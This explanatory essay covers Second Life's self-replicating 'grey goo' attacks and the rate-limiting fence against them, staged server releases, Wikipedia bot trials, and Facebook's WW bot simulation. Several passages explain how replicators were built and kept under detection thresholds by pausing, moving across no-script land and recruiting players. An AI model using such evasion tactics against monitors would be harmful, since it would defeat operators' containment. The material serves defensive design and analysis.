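Users build almost everything in Second Life, and they can put a script into anything they build. In 2005 and 2006, some of them made objects that copied themselves until the whole world slowed down or stopped. These replicators used the same commands as vending machines, weapons and building tools, so Linden Lab had a harder problem than Blizzard, which could keep Corrupted Blood in its dungeon by making pets immune to one effect.

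### How an object passes on a copy of itself

An object in Second Life has an inventory that can hold other objects, and its script can create any of them in the world. According to a scripting guide from O'Reilly, a script can only create objects that are already in the inventory, and it can't write new scripts. No single command lets an object duplicate itself. One user compared the difficulty to Russian dolls. If doll A holds doll B and B holds C, the copying eventually ends at a doll with nothing inside.

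A second command gets around this by letting one object place a copy of something it holds in another object's inventory. In the forum thread *Self Replication & "The Grid"* (2006), a user explains the steps with an object called Frank. Frank holds a script and a spare Frank, which has the script but no spare of its own. Frank's script creates a new Frank from the spare, then gives the new Frank a copy of the spare. The new Frank holds everything the first one did, so both can repeat the process. *Second Life Goo and Dancing Pigs* (2006) points out that such objects need no raw material, so they don't use up anything in their surroundings.

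In *Is there any legitimate use of self-replication?*, Takuan Daikon (2006) put that question to other users and got several answers. One described a network of relay objects, in which an object entering a region deletes itself if it finds an existing copy there and otherwise sends a copy to each neighbouring region. Francis Chung had built a flamethrower whose flames copied themselves onto anyone who brushed against them, with safeguards against endless spread. Sellers also needed the second command on its own to update products that customers already had.

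Safeguards on self-replicating objects can fail. Engadget's *Using kill-switches for safer Second Life scripts* (2009) describes "zombie cubes" that Lordfly Digeridoo made for a Halloween event. They were supposed to wander, copy themselves a little and die when attacked. Instead, huge swarms pushed users around and resisted their weapons, and Digeridoo spent a long time hunting them down.

### From one sphere to three attacks in a day

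On 23 October 2005, a user released a small sphere with a picture from the computer game Half-Life on it. According to The Escapist's *The Day the Grid Disappeared*, the spheres repeatedly doubled in number, filled their region and spilled into the neighbouring ones until all of Second Life's servers were down. The object's name, GriefSpawn, suggests that this was deliberate.

The 5.4 billion spheres mentioned in some reports can't all have existed at once. Second Life had a little over 1,000 servers and limited the number of objects in each region. Even 1,000 regions with 15,000 objects each would hold only 15 million. The figure may come from a calculation of how far the doubling would have gone, since 32 doublings of one object make about 4.3 billion.

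Linden Lab added an emergency change to a version of Second Life that it was about to release. The change let objects pass on their inventory only on land that belonged to the object's owner. This prevented a replicator from spreading across other people's land, but it also disabled many shops and other businesses that relied on the same inventory command. Users protested, and Linden Lab soon reversed the change. Had it tried the change in a few regions first, as it later did with new server code, it might have found the problem before it affected everyone.

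Similar attacks followed. Freedom to Tinker's *G-Men Called on W-Hats for WMVD* reports that Linden Lab contained at least one by taking parts of the world offline as a firebreak, and gave some users' names to the FBI. That account relies on the Second Life Herald, whose editorial director wrote the article in The Escapist, so the two sources aren't independent.

By April 2006, Pixeleen Mistral was complaining in *How to solve the self-replicating problem once and for all* (2006) that replicators kept taking the world down, and proposed charging owners for every object they created. That spring, Linden Lab instead introduced an automatic defence called the "grey goo fence". Grey goo means imaginary microscopic machines that copy themselves until they cover the Earth.

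The attacks continued despite the fence. Replicators struck three times on 18 September 2006, according to Reckoned's blog post *Grid Attacks and Approaches to Cope* (2006). The post also reports about 160 of them on one plot of land. Attackers often made replicators move around and pause between copies so that they would go unnoticed for longer.

During earlier attacks, Linden Lab had closed logins while it removed the objects, and sometimes shut down the world for hours. By September it was disabling all scripts instead. Doors, shops and games stopped working, but people could still talk and build. Reckoned described this as much better than being locked out.

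In October, Linden Lab used both measures. According to official notices reproduced by Boing Boing, the company disabled scripts and payments to objects throughout the world. It probably stopped payments because a vending machine without a working script would have taken money and delivered nothing. It also closed logins. Linden Lab then announced a rolling restart, restarting regions one after another over a few hours. Users would get a warning and could teleport to another region before theirs went down.

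Linden Lab described the restart as a way to clean out the world, but the notices don't explain how the company removed the replicators. As in LambdaMOO, a restart alone would have brought them back, so Linden Lab presumably deleted them at the same time or loaded an earlier save. Disabling scripts first would have kept replicators in regions still waiting for a restart from moving into clean ones and starting again.

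### The golden rings of 19 November 2006

Spinning golden rings, like those in the Sonic the Hedgehog games, began appearing across Second Life on Sunday, 19 November. When a user touched a ring, its script created more, according to GameSpot's *Worm closes Second Life*. The summary in Slashdot's *Second Life Hit By Massive In-Game Worm* (2006) adds that the rings chased people. The attack spread partly because most users were apparently curious enough to touch an object they had never seen before.

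The rings overloaded the central database. Garside (2006), in *Second Life splattered by Grey Goo*, quotes a notice from 2:44 p.m. Pacific time in which Linden Lab blamed the database load for slowing down the world. By then the company had isolated the replicators and was cleaning up. The Register's *Second life plagued by 'grey goo' attack* lists unreliable account balances, disappearing clothes and a loss of teleporting among the side effects. Users rely on their balances, clothes and teleporting wherever they go, so the damage wasn't limited to regions full of rings. Second Life had more than 2,700 servers, but they depended on shared data, as the scripts in Screeps do.

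News reports disagree about how long the disruption lasted, mainly because they measured different things. The Register, using a timeline from Linden Lab's posts, reports that the company detected the outbreak and cleaned the servers within 15 minutes but took about two hours to return the world more or less to normal. Millman's *Grey Goo worm covers Second Life* reports that Linden Lab closed logins for nearly 15 minutes. A Slashdot commenter remembered about 20 minutes, and Techgage gives half an hour.

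Chickowski, writing in SC Magazine, also gives half an hour but says the server was down for that time. The Slashdot commenter said that Linden Lab hadn't removed anyone who was already online. Most likely, then, the disruption lasted about two hours, and new users couldn't log in for 15 to 30 minutes of it. Scripts may have been off for much longer. On Monday evening, Mikko (2006) wrote in *Worms in Second Life*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, that users still didn't have them.

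Slashdot's summary mentions 600,000 active users, but the same commenter put the number online at about 14,000. For some of them, the harm lasted longer than the server slowdown. One user said on Linden Lab's blog that the rings had caused the walls and floor of her half-built shop to return to her inventory.

### Full regions and moving objects

Second Life had always limited the number of objects in a region, which protects the server. When a region is full, replicators can't create more copies, but nobody else can create anything there either. *Second Life Goo and Dancing Pigs* observes that this is exactly what the attackers want. The limit can therefore make it easier to deny the region to its users.

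Copies can also slow a region down before it is full. Engadget's *Long-delayed Second Life script-limitations back in the public eye* (2009) explains that the whole region stopped while each new object loaded, including any object that had just crossed the border. Simple shapes loaded in microseconds, but scripts took longer, and a replicator needs a script to work.

Landowners could ban building or disable other people's scripts. One user suggested making the building ban standard, so that large areas of empty land would act as barriers. But a replicator that is already moving can cross such land without a working script, because the server keeps calculating its flight, and the script can resume on the other side. Reckoned reported that attackers used physical movement this way.

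Users in *Self Replication & "The Grid"* calculated that an object moving 64 metres every 0.2 seconds could cross a region in 0.8 seconds and 100 regions in 80 seconds. It would meet few obstacles high up. Another user had banned building on her land and set it to return strangers' objects after one minute, but balls bounced in from neighbouring plots and overran it. Second Life Wiki's *Limits* still lists 50 metres above the ground as the height at which scripts start working again over no-script land.

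### How much time a rate limit buys

Suppose a region can hold 15,000 objects and contains one replicator whose population doubles every minute. After 13 minutes there are 8,192 copies, and the region fills up during the 14th minute. Raising the limit to 30,000 delays this by only a minute.

If the platform allows only 60 creations a minute, filling the region takes about 15,000 ÷ 60 = 250 minutes, plus a few minutes because the first copies don't use the full allowance. The limit doesn't remove any objects, but it gives staff about four hours to respond instead of 14 minutes.

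That advantage shrinks if the limit applies to each owner and many accounts own the copies. Ten accounts can create 600 objects a minute and fill the region in about 25 minutes. With 100 accounts, the limit barely slows the doubling. In 2006, users complained that attackers could freely open new accounts without proving who they were. A participant in Takuan Daikon's thread said attackers had also found ways to recruit innocent players, and advised others never to create an unknown object in an area where scripts could run.

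A single allowance for the whole region would avoid this problem, but then a replicator could use up everyone else's share. Ralph Doctorow, a user in *Self Replication & "The Grid"*, suggested a compromise. The server would monitor each region's total creation rate and slow it when it rose sharply. It would then check details such as whether the objects were on their owner's land. Because each region would do this independently, the method could also detect an attack that started in many places at once.

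### The grey goo fence

In the forum thread *Grey Goo Fence* (2006), Francis Chung understood the fence as a way to slow an attack enough for staff to deal with it by hand. Users reported a threshold of 240 creations in six seconds, above which further attempts failed. Temporary objects, which the server normally deletes after about a minute, could be removed at once if they triggered the fence.

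At 40 creations a second, an object could fill the 15,000-object region in just over six minutes without passing the threshold, so the fence didn't count all creations equally. Andrew Linden, the Linden Lab engineer responsible for it, explained in *Grey goo fence status?* (Francis Chung, 2006) that the fence added "danger points" when objects created by other objects made more in turn, and when objects moved physically. Chung had measured the fence stopping harmless scripts at fewer than 25 creations a second. Linden replied that it was probably working as designed and that Chung's objects were collecting extra points.

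Builders had many such complaints. The fence caused XyObjects, a popular building tool, to fail when creating more complex objects. Aryn Lassard used an object to hand out examples to fewer than ten people in a scripting class. It made about 20 deliveries in a minute, far below the threshold, and more than half failed. Linden traced this to recent changes that treated certain uses of objects' names as suspicious. He called the changes a bad idea and removed them from the next version.

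Chung proposed switching the fence off wherever an object's owner was in the same region or had permanent building rights on the land. An attack on the whole world would have to spread beyond those areas, where the fence would still catch it. Linden preferred to lower the fence for owners who were present instead of removing it. On 31 May 2006, he announced that objects worn by a user could create others without hitting the fence, which made some weapons work again. Lex Neva, another user, had argued that this was fairly safe because, although a worn object might produce 40 or 50 copies a second, those copies would still hit the fence when they multiplied.

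Chung's broader exemption would have worked less well against attackers who recruited others. If an innocent player owned a replicator and was standing beside it, the fence would not have stopped it. Other suggestions included slowing scripts down without making them fail, which Linden wanted to try, and selling licences for trusted objects. One user wanted Linden Lab to log suspicious behaviour and ban the people responsible. Linden answered that only technical solutions could keep up as the world grew.

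Neva pointed out that a replicator could also get around the fence by crossing into the next region, where it would find a fresh fence. By late September 2006, Linden had built a way to block self-replicating objects from crossing, according to a staff notice that a user copied into the thread. It isn't clear whether this was in use everywhere when the rings appeared two months later. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist, said in TechNewsWorld's *Second Life Target of Self-Replicating Worm* that the rings' author had evidently found a hole in Linden Lab's filters, but he didn't identify it. The rings waited for people to touch them, which could have kept the rate of creation below the threshold, but nobody has confirmed that this was how they got through.

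### Present limits and later outbreaks

A full region on Linden Lab's mainland can now hold 22,500 "prims", the basic shapes from which users build objects, according to Second Life Wiki. Full private regions allow 20,000, or 30,000 as an option, and two smaller types allow 5,000 and 1,000. There is a separate reserve for temporary objects. If L is the region's limit and N the number of prims already there, the region can hold

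**L − N + min(0.5 × L, 1,000)**

temporary prims. A full mainland region therefore still has room for 1,000, so a user's gun can fire even when nobody can build, until temporary replicators use up the reserve as well.

The wiki gives no threshold for the fence. In *Gray Goo Fence*, Valradica Vanek (April 2007) asked for one because a distance sensor that fired a tiny object every second had suddenly stopped working. Firing every three seconds fixed this, but other users knew of no published rules that guaranteed that rate would work. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for attackers to stay just below it, but it also leaves honest builders to find the limit by trial and error.

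One limit that users do know is a 0.1-second delay after each object a script creates. SamanthaTekcat Resident calculates in *Give Estate Managers/Sim Owners the Ability to Set RezObject Delay* that this allows about 540 objects a minute in practice. Weapon makers exceed this rate by using several scripts in turn. If nothing else stopped them, ten scripts could create 5,400 objects a minute and fill an empty mainland region in just over four minutes. The request refers to the region's grey goo protections as still in place.

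Reports of outbreaks after 2006 are sparse and mostly informal. In the 2007 thread, Senuka Harbinger, who was developing artificial life, said that a duplication bug could still bypass the fence, fill a region and crash it within minutes. Engadget reported that by 2009 Linden Lab had a special tool for removing runaway objects. It also advised builders to put off switches in their objects. An object can shut itself down after a certain date, when it crosses a border, or when it receives a secret phrase that its owner broadcasts across the region. These switches would have helped with the zombie cubes, but an attacker has no reason to install them.

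## Releasing to a part first: Second Life's server channels and Wikipedia's bot trials

Linden Lab now usually releases new server code to some regions of Second Life first and waits before releasing it to the rest, which it did not do with its emergency change in 2005. Wikipedia's volunteers similarly require automated editors to complete a small supervised trial before working freely.

### From a test grid to the whole world

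A complete set of Second Life regions is called a grid. Besides the main grid, Linden Lab runs a test grid where users can try new server code before its release. According to Second Life Wiki's *Preview Grid*, it has about 120 regions, some modelled on places in the main world. Users arrive with copies of their possessions but can't take money or objects back, so they lose nothing if a vending machine malfunctions there. The test grid is also less crowded than the main one, so it is a poor place to test how a busy shop will behave.

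The next step takes place on the main grid, and in 2008 Linden Lab moved through it quickly. Engadget's *SLS 1.22.3 rolling out this week* (2008) describes an update that spent less than a day on the test grid before going to about 160 simulators, the server programs that run regions. Linden Lab planned to update half the world the next morning and the other half the morning after.

The company later divided the main grid into channels, which are groups of regions running the same version of the server software. Most regions belong to the main channel. The others belong to release-candidate channels, which receive an update before Linden Lab decides whether to release it to everyone. Second Life Wiki's *Beta/Magnum* describes one that covers up to about 10% of the grid. Linden Lab installs an update there on a Wednesday. If it remains stable, the whole grid receives it the following Tuesday.

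modemworld.me's *Of channels and restarts* (2011), a post on a blog that follows Second Life, says that a bad update would now affect 10% of the grid, compared with 20% under the earlier system. Updates also became smaller, so it was easier to work out which change had caused a problem. When one of them disrupted a popular kind of breedable horse, it affected only the horses in that channel.

By 2019, about 70% of regions were in the main channel and roughly 10% were in each of three candidate channels, according to modemworld.me's *Lab notes updates to SL simulator deployments* (2019). An update sent to all three candidate channels would therefore reach about 30% of regions first. Linden Lab still uses the channels. According to notes in modemworld.me's *2026 week #46* (2026), an update called Nectarine was on one candidate channel in September 2026 and was stable across the grid in mid-October.

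### The update withdrawn in February 2023

On 1 February 2023, Linden Lab began installing an update on its candidate channels at 7 a.m. It received the first reports of broken scripts at 8:30. By 9:00 it was clear that the installation had to stop, and by 9:30 the company had begun returning regions to the previous version.

According to Second Life, the bug affected how the server identified scripts. An object can contain several scripts, and the server sometimes refers to each by an identifier that is valid only within that object. In the new code, all of these identifiers pointed to the object's first script, so the server marked only that script as running and signaled only that script when someone touched the object. A door with a single script would still have opened, but a vending machine with one script for its menu and another for deliveries might have shown the menu and delivered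 nothing.

The old code didn't restart the scripts that had stopped, presumably because the regions had already saved them as not running. At noon, Linden Lab chose a second repair, which would get the scripts working again but might erase changes that users had made since the update. The company finished the code for this repair at 1:15 p.m. and had every region running by 2:25.

The incident lasted six hours, and Linden Lab reverted 7,029 regions. Linden Lab's *Recent Outages*, about problems a year earlier, gives just over 12,000 regions as 40% of the grid, so the total was then about 30,000. If the total had changed little by 2023, the bad update reached a little under a quarter of the world. Scripts elsewhere kept working, and many affected users noticed the fault quickly.

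Withdrawing an update also brings back the fault it was meant to fix. In mid-July 2026, Linden Lab installed an urgent fix for a fault that crashed some users' viewers, the programs they use to see and move around the world. The fix caused login and teleport problems, and the company began withdrawing it on 4 August. modemworld.me's *2026 week #35* (2026) warned that the crashes could happen again and advised users to wait a minute or two before returning to the same region.

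### A sample with too few of the affected scripts

In September 2019, an update got through the candidate stage and broke scripts when it reached the main channel. The update changed how the server scheduled scripts, to improve performance. Many objects in Second Life create another object and immediately send it a message or goods. As Linden Lab's *Parent/Child object Script Communications* explains, the new object's script may not have started listening yet, so the transfer can fail. Such failures had always been possible, but the faster scheduler made the timing less predictable.

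Linden Lab installed the update on the main channel on Tuesday, 24 September, and had rolled the whole grid back to an older version by early Saturday. modemworld.me's *Simulator Version Rollback September 27th / 28th* (2019) quotes Simon Linden, an engineer, as saying that the fault could "fail once and then work fine the next time", which made it hard to catch even for someone using an affected object.

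It was harder still because few of the affected scripts were in the candidate regions, which Linden Lab attributed to bad luck. modemworld.me's *Second Life* (2019) also attributes the failure to the sample of regions. A longer trial on the same regions might not have helped much, since they would still have contained few of the affected scripts. The blog dates the candidate stage to 11 September, but 18 September is more likely, because the version it names is timestamped 13 September and Linden Lab refers to the week before the main release.

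In *Simulator Release Channel Improvements* (August 2019), Linden Lab announced plans to make each candidate channel more representative of the whole grid. Owners can ask for their regions to be included in these channels or kept out, but the company encouraged them to let it choose, especially if their regions were unusual. An owner with a busy shop and complicated scripts has good reason to stay out, and if enough of them do, the sample will make an update look safer than it is.

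A group of connected regions is sometimes a better test than a random sample. Vehicles often have trouble crossing the border between two regions, and in 2026 Linden Lab developed new code for these crossings. It put the code on a separate candidate channel called Breeze, which included almost all of the Blake Sea regions, a stretch of connected water used for sailing. If Linden Lab had instead picked 10% of all regions at random, only about 1% of borders would have had the new code on both sides, so users would rarely have tested a crossing between two updated regions.

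### Wikipedia: one agent and a few edits

Wikipedia, a shared platform without avatars, admits agents one at a time. The English edition's bot policy requires operators to get approval for each task a bot, or automated editor, will carry out. An operator normally creates a separate account for the bot and files a public request explaining what the bot will do and how often it will run.

Experienced volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group can then allow a trial limited to a certain number of edits or days. Fifty edits is a common limit. The bot edits real pages, and the volunteers and anyone else can check its edits. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of each page, so reviewers can see exactly what the bot changed and usually undo a mistake in a few seconds. If they find a problem, the operator can correct the program and ask for another trial.

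After approval, the account normally receives a bot flag, which marks its edits as automated and lets other editors hide them from their lists of recent changes. Without the flag, a bot making thousands of routine edits would make everyone else's edits hard to find in those lists. But the flag also means fewer people see the bot's work just as it begins to edit in large numbers.

The policy therefore also limits how fast bots can edit. A bot doing routine work may make about one edit every ten seconds, and a bot doing urgent work may make about one edit every five seconds. Operators can also have their bots pause when Wikipedia's database servers fall behind. An administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or does something outside its approved task, but people still have to repair the edits it has already made.

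In 2009, Anybot created thousands of short Wikipedia articles about algae from a database, and many contained errors. Checking them all would have taken people who knew algae a very long time, so editors agreed to delete the articles in bulk. Reviewers who aren't biologists can easily check a page's layout, but they can miss a false statement about a species.

The approval rules depend on what a program does, so they also cover language-model agents. Other rules deal with text that people copy from a model. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to quickly delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed model output, such as references to works that don't exist. In November 2025, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. An agent built for that purpose would now conflict with the guideline before its reviewers had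 any edits to check.

### How long a trial has to run

Suppose an agent has a probability p of producing a particular fault in any hour. The chance that it gets through one hour without the fault is 1 − p. If each hour is independent of the others, the chance of n clean hours is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

**1 − (1 − p)^n.**

Here n is the number of agent-hours, so n = 1,200 for 50 agents running for 24 hours. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 agent-hours on average, the trial has a 1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70% chance of revealing it, and about three in ten such trials would miss it.

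To raise the chance to 95%, the platform needs (1 − p)^n to equal 0.05. Solving for n gives

**n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p,**

or about 3,000 agent-hours when p is 1/1,000. The same 50 agents would have to run for 60 hours. The formula also shows how little a clean trial may prove. After 3,000 hours without a fault, a rate of up to about one in 1,000 is still plausible. At that rate, 1,000 agents running around the clock would produce 24 faults a day.

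For a Wikipedia bot, n can be the number of edits. A bot that damages one page in 100 has about a 39% chance of damaging at least one page in a trial of 50 edits. If it then edits every ten seconds, it will make 8,640 edits a day and damage about 86 pages. For this reason, approval after 50 good edits works best for simple, repetitive tasks, where a bug is likely to affect a large share of the edits. Fifty good edits are much weaker evidence about a language-model agent, which may handle 50 pages well and misread the next.

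Someone also has to recognise the fault. If observers notice only a quarter of faults, the 1,200-hour trial's chance of revealing one falls from 70% to about 26%. Simon Linden's timing fault would have been hard to recognise, since a user who tried again and succeeded might never have reported it.

The assumption that hours are independent can also fail. Fifty copies of an agent that all work in the same quiet village may repeat the same few situations for 60 hours. If a fault occurs only in a crowded market, p is zero in the village, and no number of hours there will reveal it. Other faults appear only after a long run. modemworld.me's *2026 week 48* (2026) mentions a fix for a memory leak in Second Life that could eventually crash a region. If a leak takes ten days to fill the memory, a six-day trial on 1,000 regions will produce 6,000 region-days without a crash.

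### What 100 agents can't show about 1,000

Faults that arise between agents are harder to find in a small trial. A world with 1,000 agents has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, while a trial with 100 of those agents has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950, or about 1% of the total. For a fault that needs three particular agents, the trial contains only about 0.1% of the possible groups of three.

Suppose each pair of trading agents has a one-in-500,000 chance per hour of getting stuck in a loop, reselling the same sack of grain to each other. Such a loop would start about once an hour with all 1,000 agents active, but only about once in 100 hours with 100 agents, so a day-long trial with 100 agents would have a 21% chance of revealing the problem.

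This calculation assumes that every agent can meet every other, but in a large world agents may deal mainly with a few neighbours. If 1,000 agents live in ten separate towns of 100, a trial covering one whole town includes every pair that can meet there, which is a tenth of the world's total. A trial with ten agents from each town would include only about 1% of that total. The Breeze channel has the same advantage as the whole-town trial because its regions border one another.

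A small trial can miss a fault that depends on total load, even when the agents never interact. Suppose a server can handle 600 requests a second and each agent sends one request a second. A trial with 100 agents uses a sixth of the capacity and runs smoothly, however often the platform repeats it. With 1,000 agents, the server is over capacity by 400 requests a second. SpaceMolt, a game for AI agents, had an outage that appeared only under load.

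Second Life had a similar problem in January 2022. Linden Lab restarts its simulators in batches every week. After an upgrade, restarting the usual number at once overloaded the system, and more than 12,000 regions became stuck. Linden Lab brought them back in smaller batches, repaired some blocks of regions by hand, and found a batch size that worked better. A test with a few dozen regions could have shown that each one restarted correctly, but not how many could restart at once.

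### Load tests, smaller steps and automatic stops

A platform can run a load test before release to look for this kind of fault, using simple programs to imitate the full number of agents. For the server with 600 requests a second, a thousand dummy agents sending one request each would reveal the shortage in minutes. But dummy agents do only what their designers expect. Real agents may all rush to the same market when a price changes, and they may retry failed requests, adding load to an already overloaded server.

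Another remedy is to add agents gradually. DeepMind, for example, has planned its work with agents in EVE Online in stages. If the platform doubles the number of agents at each step, load grows predictably. A server that is 40% busy with 500 agents will probably be about 80% busy with 1,000, as long as each agent's use stays the same. The number of pairs of agents grows faster. If 1,000 is the final number, going from 500 to 1,000 adds about three quarters of all the pairs, so the last step needs at least as much attention as the first. Going from 900 to 1,000 adds only about 19%, so smaller steps are useful near the end.

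Engineers call a limited first release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) recommends comparing the canary with a control group that runs the old version at the same time. Comparing it with the previous week's results is less reliable, because a holiday or a sudden rise in visitors could look like an effect of the update.

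The canary also has to be large enough to distinguish the difference from chance, although a larger canary exposes more users to the fault. Suppose 1% of regions crash on a normal day. A group of 3,000 regions would then have about 30 crashes, usually varying by five or six by chance. An update that doubled the rate would cause about 60, well outside that variation. In a pilot of 160 regions, like the one in 2008, the same doubling would raise the average only from 1.6 crashes to 3.2, and nobody could tell whether the update was responsible.

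With a control group, the platform can decide in advance how large a difference between the two groups to allow, and stop the release automatically when the difference exceeds that limit. In February 2023, the first reports reached Linden Lab after 90 minutes, and the decision to stop took up to half an hour more. The bug had switched off scripts, and a server can count how many scripts are running. A rule that halted the installation when the share of running scripts fell well below the share on the main channel might have stopped it after the first few hundred regions. The same rule would probably have missed the 2019 fault, in which scripts kept running but sometimes failed to pass on a message.

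Stopping automatically also requires a rollback that works on the real platform. On 26 January 2022, a day after the failed restarts, Linden Lab tried to install a change that would collect information about group chat. The procedure had worked in testing but failed on the main grid. The company then tried to roll back the change, but that failed too. Users had trouble logging in, chatting in groups and seeing who was online until staff found the problem and completed the rollback.

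## Facebook's WW: bots on the live platform, kept apart from its users

A staged release still exposes some users to every fault testing missed. Facebook (now Meta) tries to catch some of these faults earlier with WW, a simulation in which bots play the users and act through the platform's real code. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues call the general method web-enabled simulation in *WES* (2020). The name WW refers to a smaller version of the World Wide Web, according to Meta's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (2020).

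Each bot is a program that controls a test account. It calls the platform's internal software directly instead of loading pages or clicking buttons. Its messages and friend requests to other bots go through the same back-end code on the company's servers as those of real users.

The simplest bots choose at random from a list of actions. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. To simulate a scam, Ahlgren and colleagues reward one bot for finding suitable victims, while the potential victims are bots that follow fixed rules. Facebook's other examples include bots that try to buy guns or drugs, search for forbidden content, or collect as much data about each other as they can.

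### Why a separate model wasn't enough

In a traditional simulation, programmers write a simplified model of the platform and run the bots inside it. Such a model can't harm real users, but it leaves out most of the platform's code. Facebook had several hundred million lines of code, and its engineers made more than 100,000 changes a week, so a detailed model would have been out of date almost immediately.

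A model can also leave out the faults engineers are looking for. Suppose friend requests fail only when two people send them to each other at the same moment, because two servers then try to update the same record. A model based on how friend requests are supposed to work would process both correctly. Ahlgren and colleagues accept that traditional models suit some questions, but argue that problems found on the real infrastructure are easier to act on.

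The bots don't always have to be realistic. A community of bots that regularly sent each other messages was enough to test Facebook Messenger, and some faults showed up as a drop in the number of messages sent. Simulating a scam requires more realistic bots, because both the scammer and the victims have to behave roughly as people would.

Ahlgren and colleagues call faults that arise through interactions between users "social bugs". A test with a single user can miss them even if it covers the whole system. According to Facebook's own analysis, social bugs made up as much as 25% of the most impactful bugs on the live platform, and automatic checks could have recognised at least 10% of these social bugs.

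The paper doesn't give the number of bugs examined or explain how the company judged their impact. The figures also don't show how many of these bugs WW would have caught, since the bots would first have had to trigger them.

### Reading a message can change it

WW's designers distinguish actions, which can change the platform's state, from observations, which can't. A read-only bot can only observe, so it may be able to work with real users' data. A writer bot can also act, which makes it riskier. A fully isolated bot can neither read nor change anything that would affect real users' experience.

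Some operations that seem only to observe the platform also change it. When someone reads a message, the platform may mark it as read and clear the notification. If a bot opened a real user's unread message, the user might never notice that it had arrived. Ahlgren and colleagues therefore split reading into two steps. The bot first gets the message, an action that happens once and may update the message's status. It can then observe the text repeatedly without changing anything. A read-only bot can't carry out the first step.

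This classification has to be updated when the platform changes. If a programmer adds a counter that tells people how many visitors their profile has had, viewing a profile changes from an observation to an action, and a read-only bot that looks at 10,000 profiles increments 10,000 counters. Ahlgren and colleagues don't explain how they would detect such a change.

### The mechanism, privacy rules and artificial friends

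A bot's actions and observations pass through a software layer called the mechanism. The mechanism can restrict what a bot does, for example with a rate limit, or hide part of the platform from it. It can also offer bots features that the platform doesn't have yet.

Engineers can use this layer for experiments as well as containment. To test a new privacy restriction in WW, they can adjust the layer so that the bots behave as if the restriction already existed. This is faster than changing the code in a copy of the platform, because building software of that size can take minutes or even hours. Each bot has its own settings, so many versions can run at once while a program searches for settings that obstruct scammers but barely affect ordinary users. Engineers still decide whether to change the real platform. Because the layer also contains the bots, giving them more freedom for an experiment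 could weaken their isolation.

WW also relies on the platform's privacy rules, which determine who can see each photo, post or account. A rule could make a bot's post visible only to other bots. Facebook already used privacy rules throughout its platform, so it didn't need to build a separate permission system.

However, one purpose of WW is to find bugs in those same rules. A bot might repeatedly try to open another bot's private photos. If it succeeds after a code change, engineers have probably found a bug. The same bug might let the bot see real users' photos, so a test of the privacy rules needs at least one other barrier.

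Facebook's plans for writer bots included large artificial social graphs, which are networks of connected accounts. If all of a bot's friends are bots, and all of their friends are too, its messages and posts cannot reach a real user through friendships. Ahlgren and colleagues expect that fully isolated bots on such a graph could do anything without extra restrictions from the mechanism.

However, the bots' social graph has to be closed to real users. One accidental friendship between a bot and a real user might lead the platform to suggest more bots to that user. The designers have to find every route between bots and users, including search results, friend suggestions and notifications, because an overlooked route could let bots out, as stored pets let Corrupted Blood out of its dungeon.

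### Counting bots and sharing servers

Bots can interfere with the platform's measurements without contacting a user. Suppose users send a billion messages a day, and a fault stops 50 million of them. On the same day, a million bots start sending 100 messages each. The platform counts 1.05 billion messages and appears to be doing better, although 5% of users' messages are missing. When the simulation ends, the total falls by 100 million, which might look like a new outage.

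To prevent this, the platform has to identify which accounts are bots and separate their logs from those of real users. Facebook did this with its existing configuration tools, which required few changes to the live code. The separation makes the simulation slightly less realistic, because the platform no longer treats bots exactly like people. For example, a test with bots may miss a fault that affects only the code that counts real users' messages.

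Bots also share servers with real users, so even read-only bots could slow the platform. Ahlgren and colleagues say that isolation must reduce the risk of bots crashing the live system or consuming too many of its resources, but they don't give computing budgets or describe how a shutdown would work. The mechanism's rate limits could help. WW also had monitoring, alarms and staff on call, although the paper presents these as ways to keep WW itself reliable.

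### Testing the simulation

WW can contain bugs of its own, and they are hard to recognise because nobody knows in advance what a community of bots should do. If scammers find 83 victims in a simulation, there is no correct number to compare this with. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) describes a way around this called metamorphic testing, which compares several runs whose results should be related in a known way. For example, scammers limited to ten messages a day should not usually find more victims than scammers limited to 20. If they do, the simulation probably has a bug.

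Facebook's testing tool, MIA, had more than 40 such tests and automatically commented on relevant code changes. It could run a useful selection of the tests within 20 minutes, fast enough for engineers reviewing a change.

The main problem the paper's abstract reports is flakiness, meaning that a test sometimes passes and sometimes fails without a relevant change to the code. About half of the online tests were flaky, compared with none in WW's offline mode. If 20 flaky tests each failed by chance one time in ten, about 88% of harmless code changes would cause at least one false alarm, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

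Simulations on the live platform are hard to repeat exactly. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that the platform's code and social graph keep changing, and that the simulation may get different resources on each run. Speeding up the simulated clock can also trigger timing errors, because the bots interact faster. Testing offline avoids some of this variation but probably loses some of the realism for which Facebook built WW.

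### WW since 2020

In July 2020, Meta described the project as in a "research-only stage". A year later, *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* (2021) called WW a deployed model that ran alongside the platform and both drew on and contributed to its behaviour.

*Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) reports on safety tests that ran in WW between June and August 2022. In each test, one bot posts harmful content and another reports it. The platform creates a review job, and a third bot plays the human reviewer. The test passes if the platform then takes the same action as in an earlier real case, such as deleting the post.

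The bots' reports enter the same review system as real users' reports, so having a bot respond to them should keep human reviewers from spending time on fake reports. It also makes the test automatic. Information also flows from the real platform into WW, because the tests are based on records of what users reported and how reviewers responded.

A tool called ALPACAS produced 2,464 candidate tests from more than three million records. These raised average coverage of violation types from 3.5% to 24.1% in the part of the safety system under study. The tool then removed unreliable tests until 39 remained. Those passed 99.84% of the time on average, so the whole set would produce about one failure every 16 runs. Because the tool had selected these tests for reliability, their high pass rate is little evidence of how many faults they could find.

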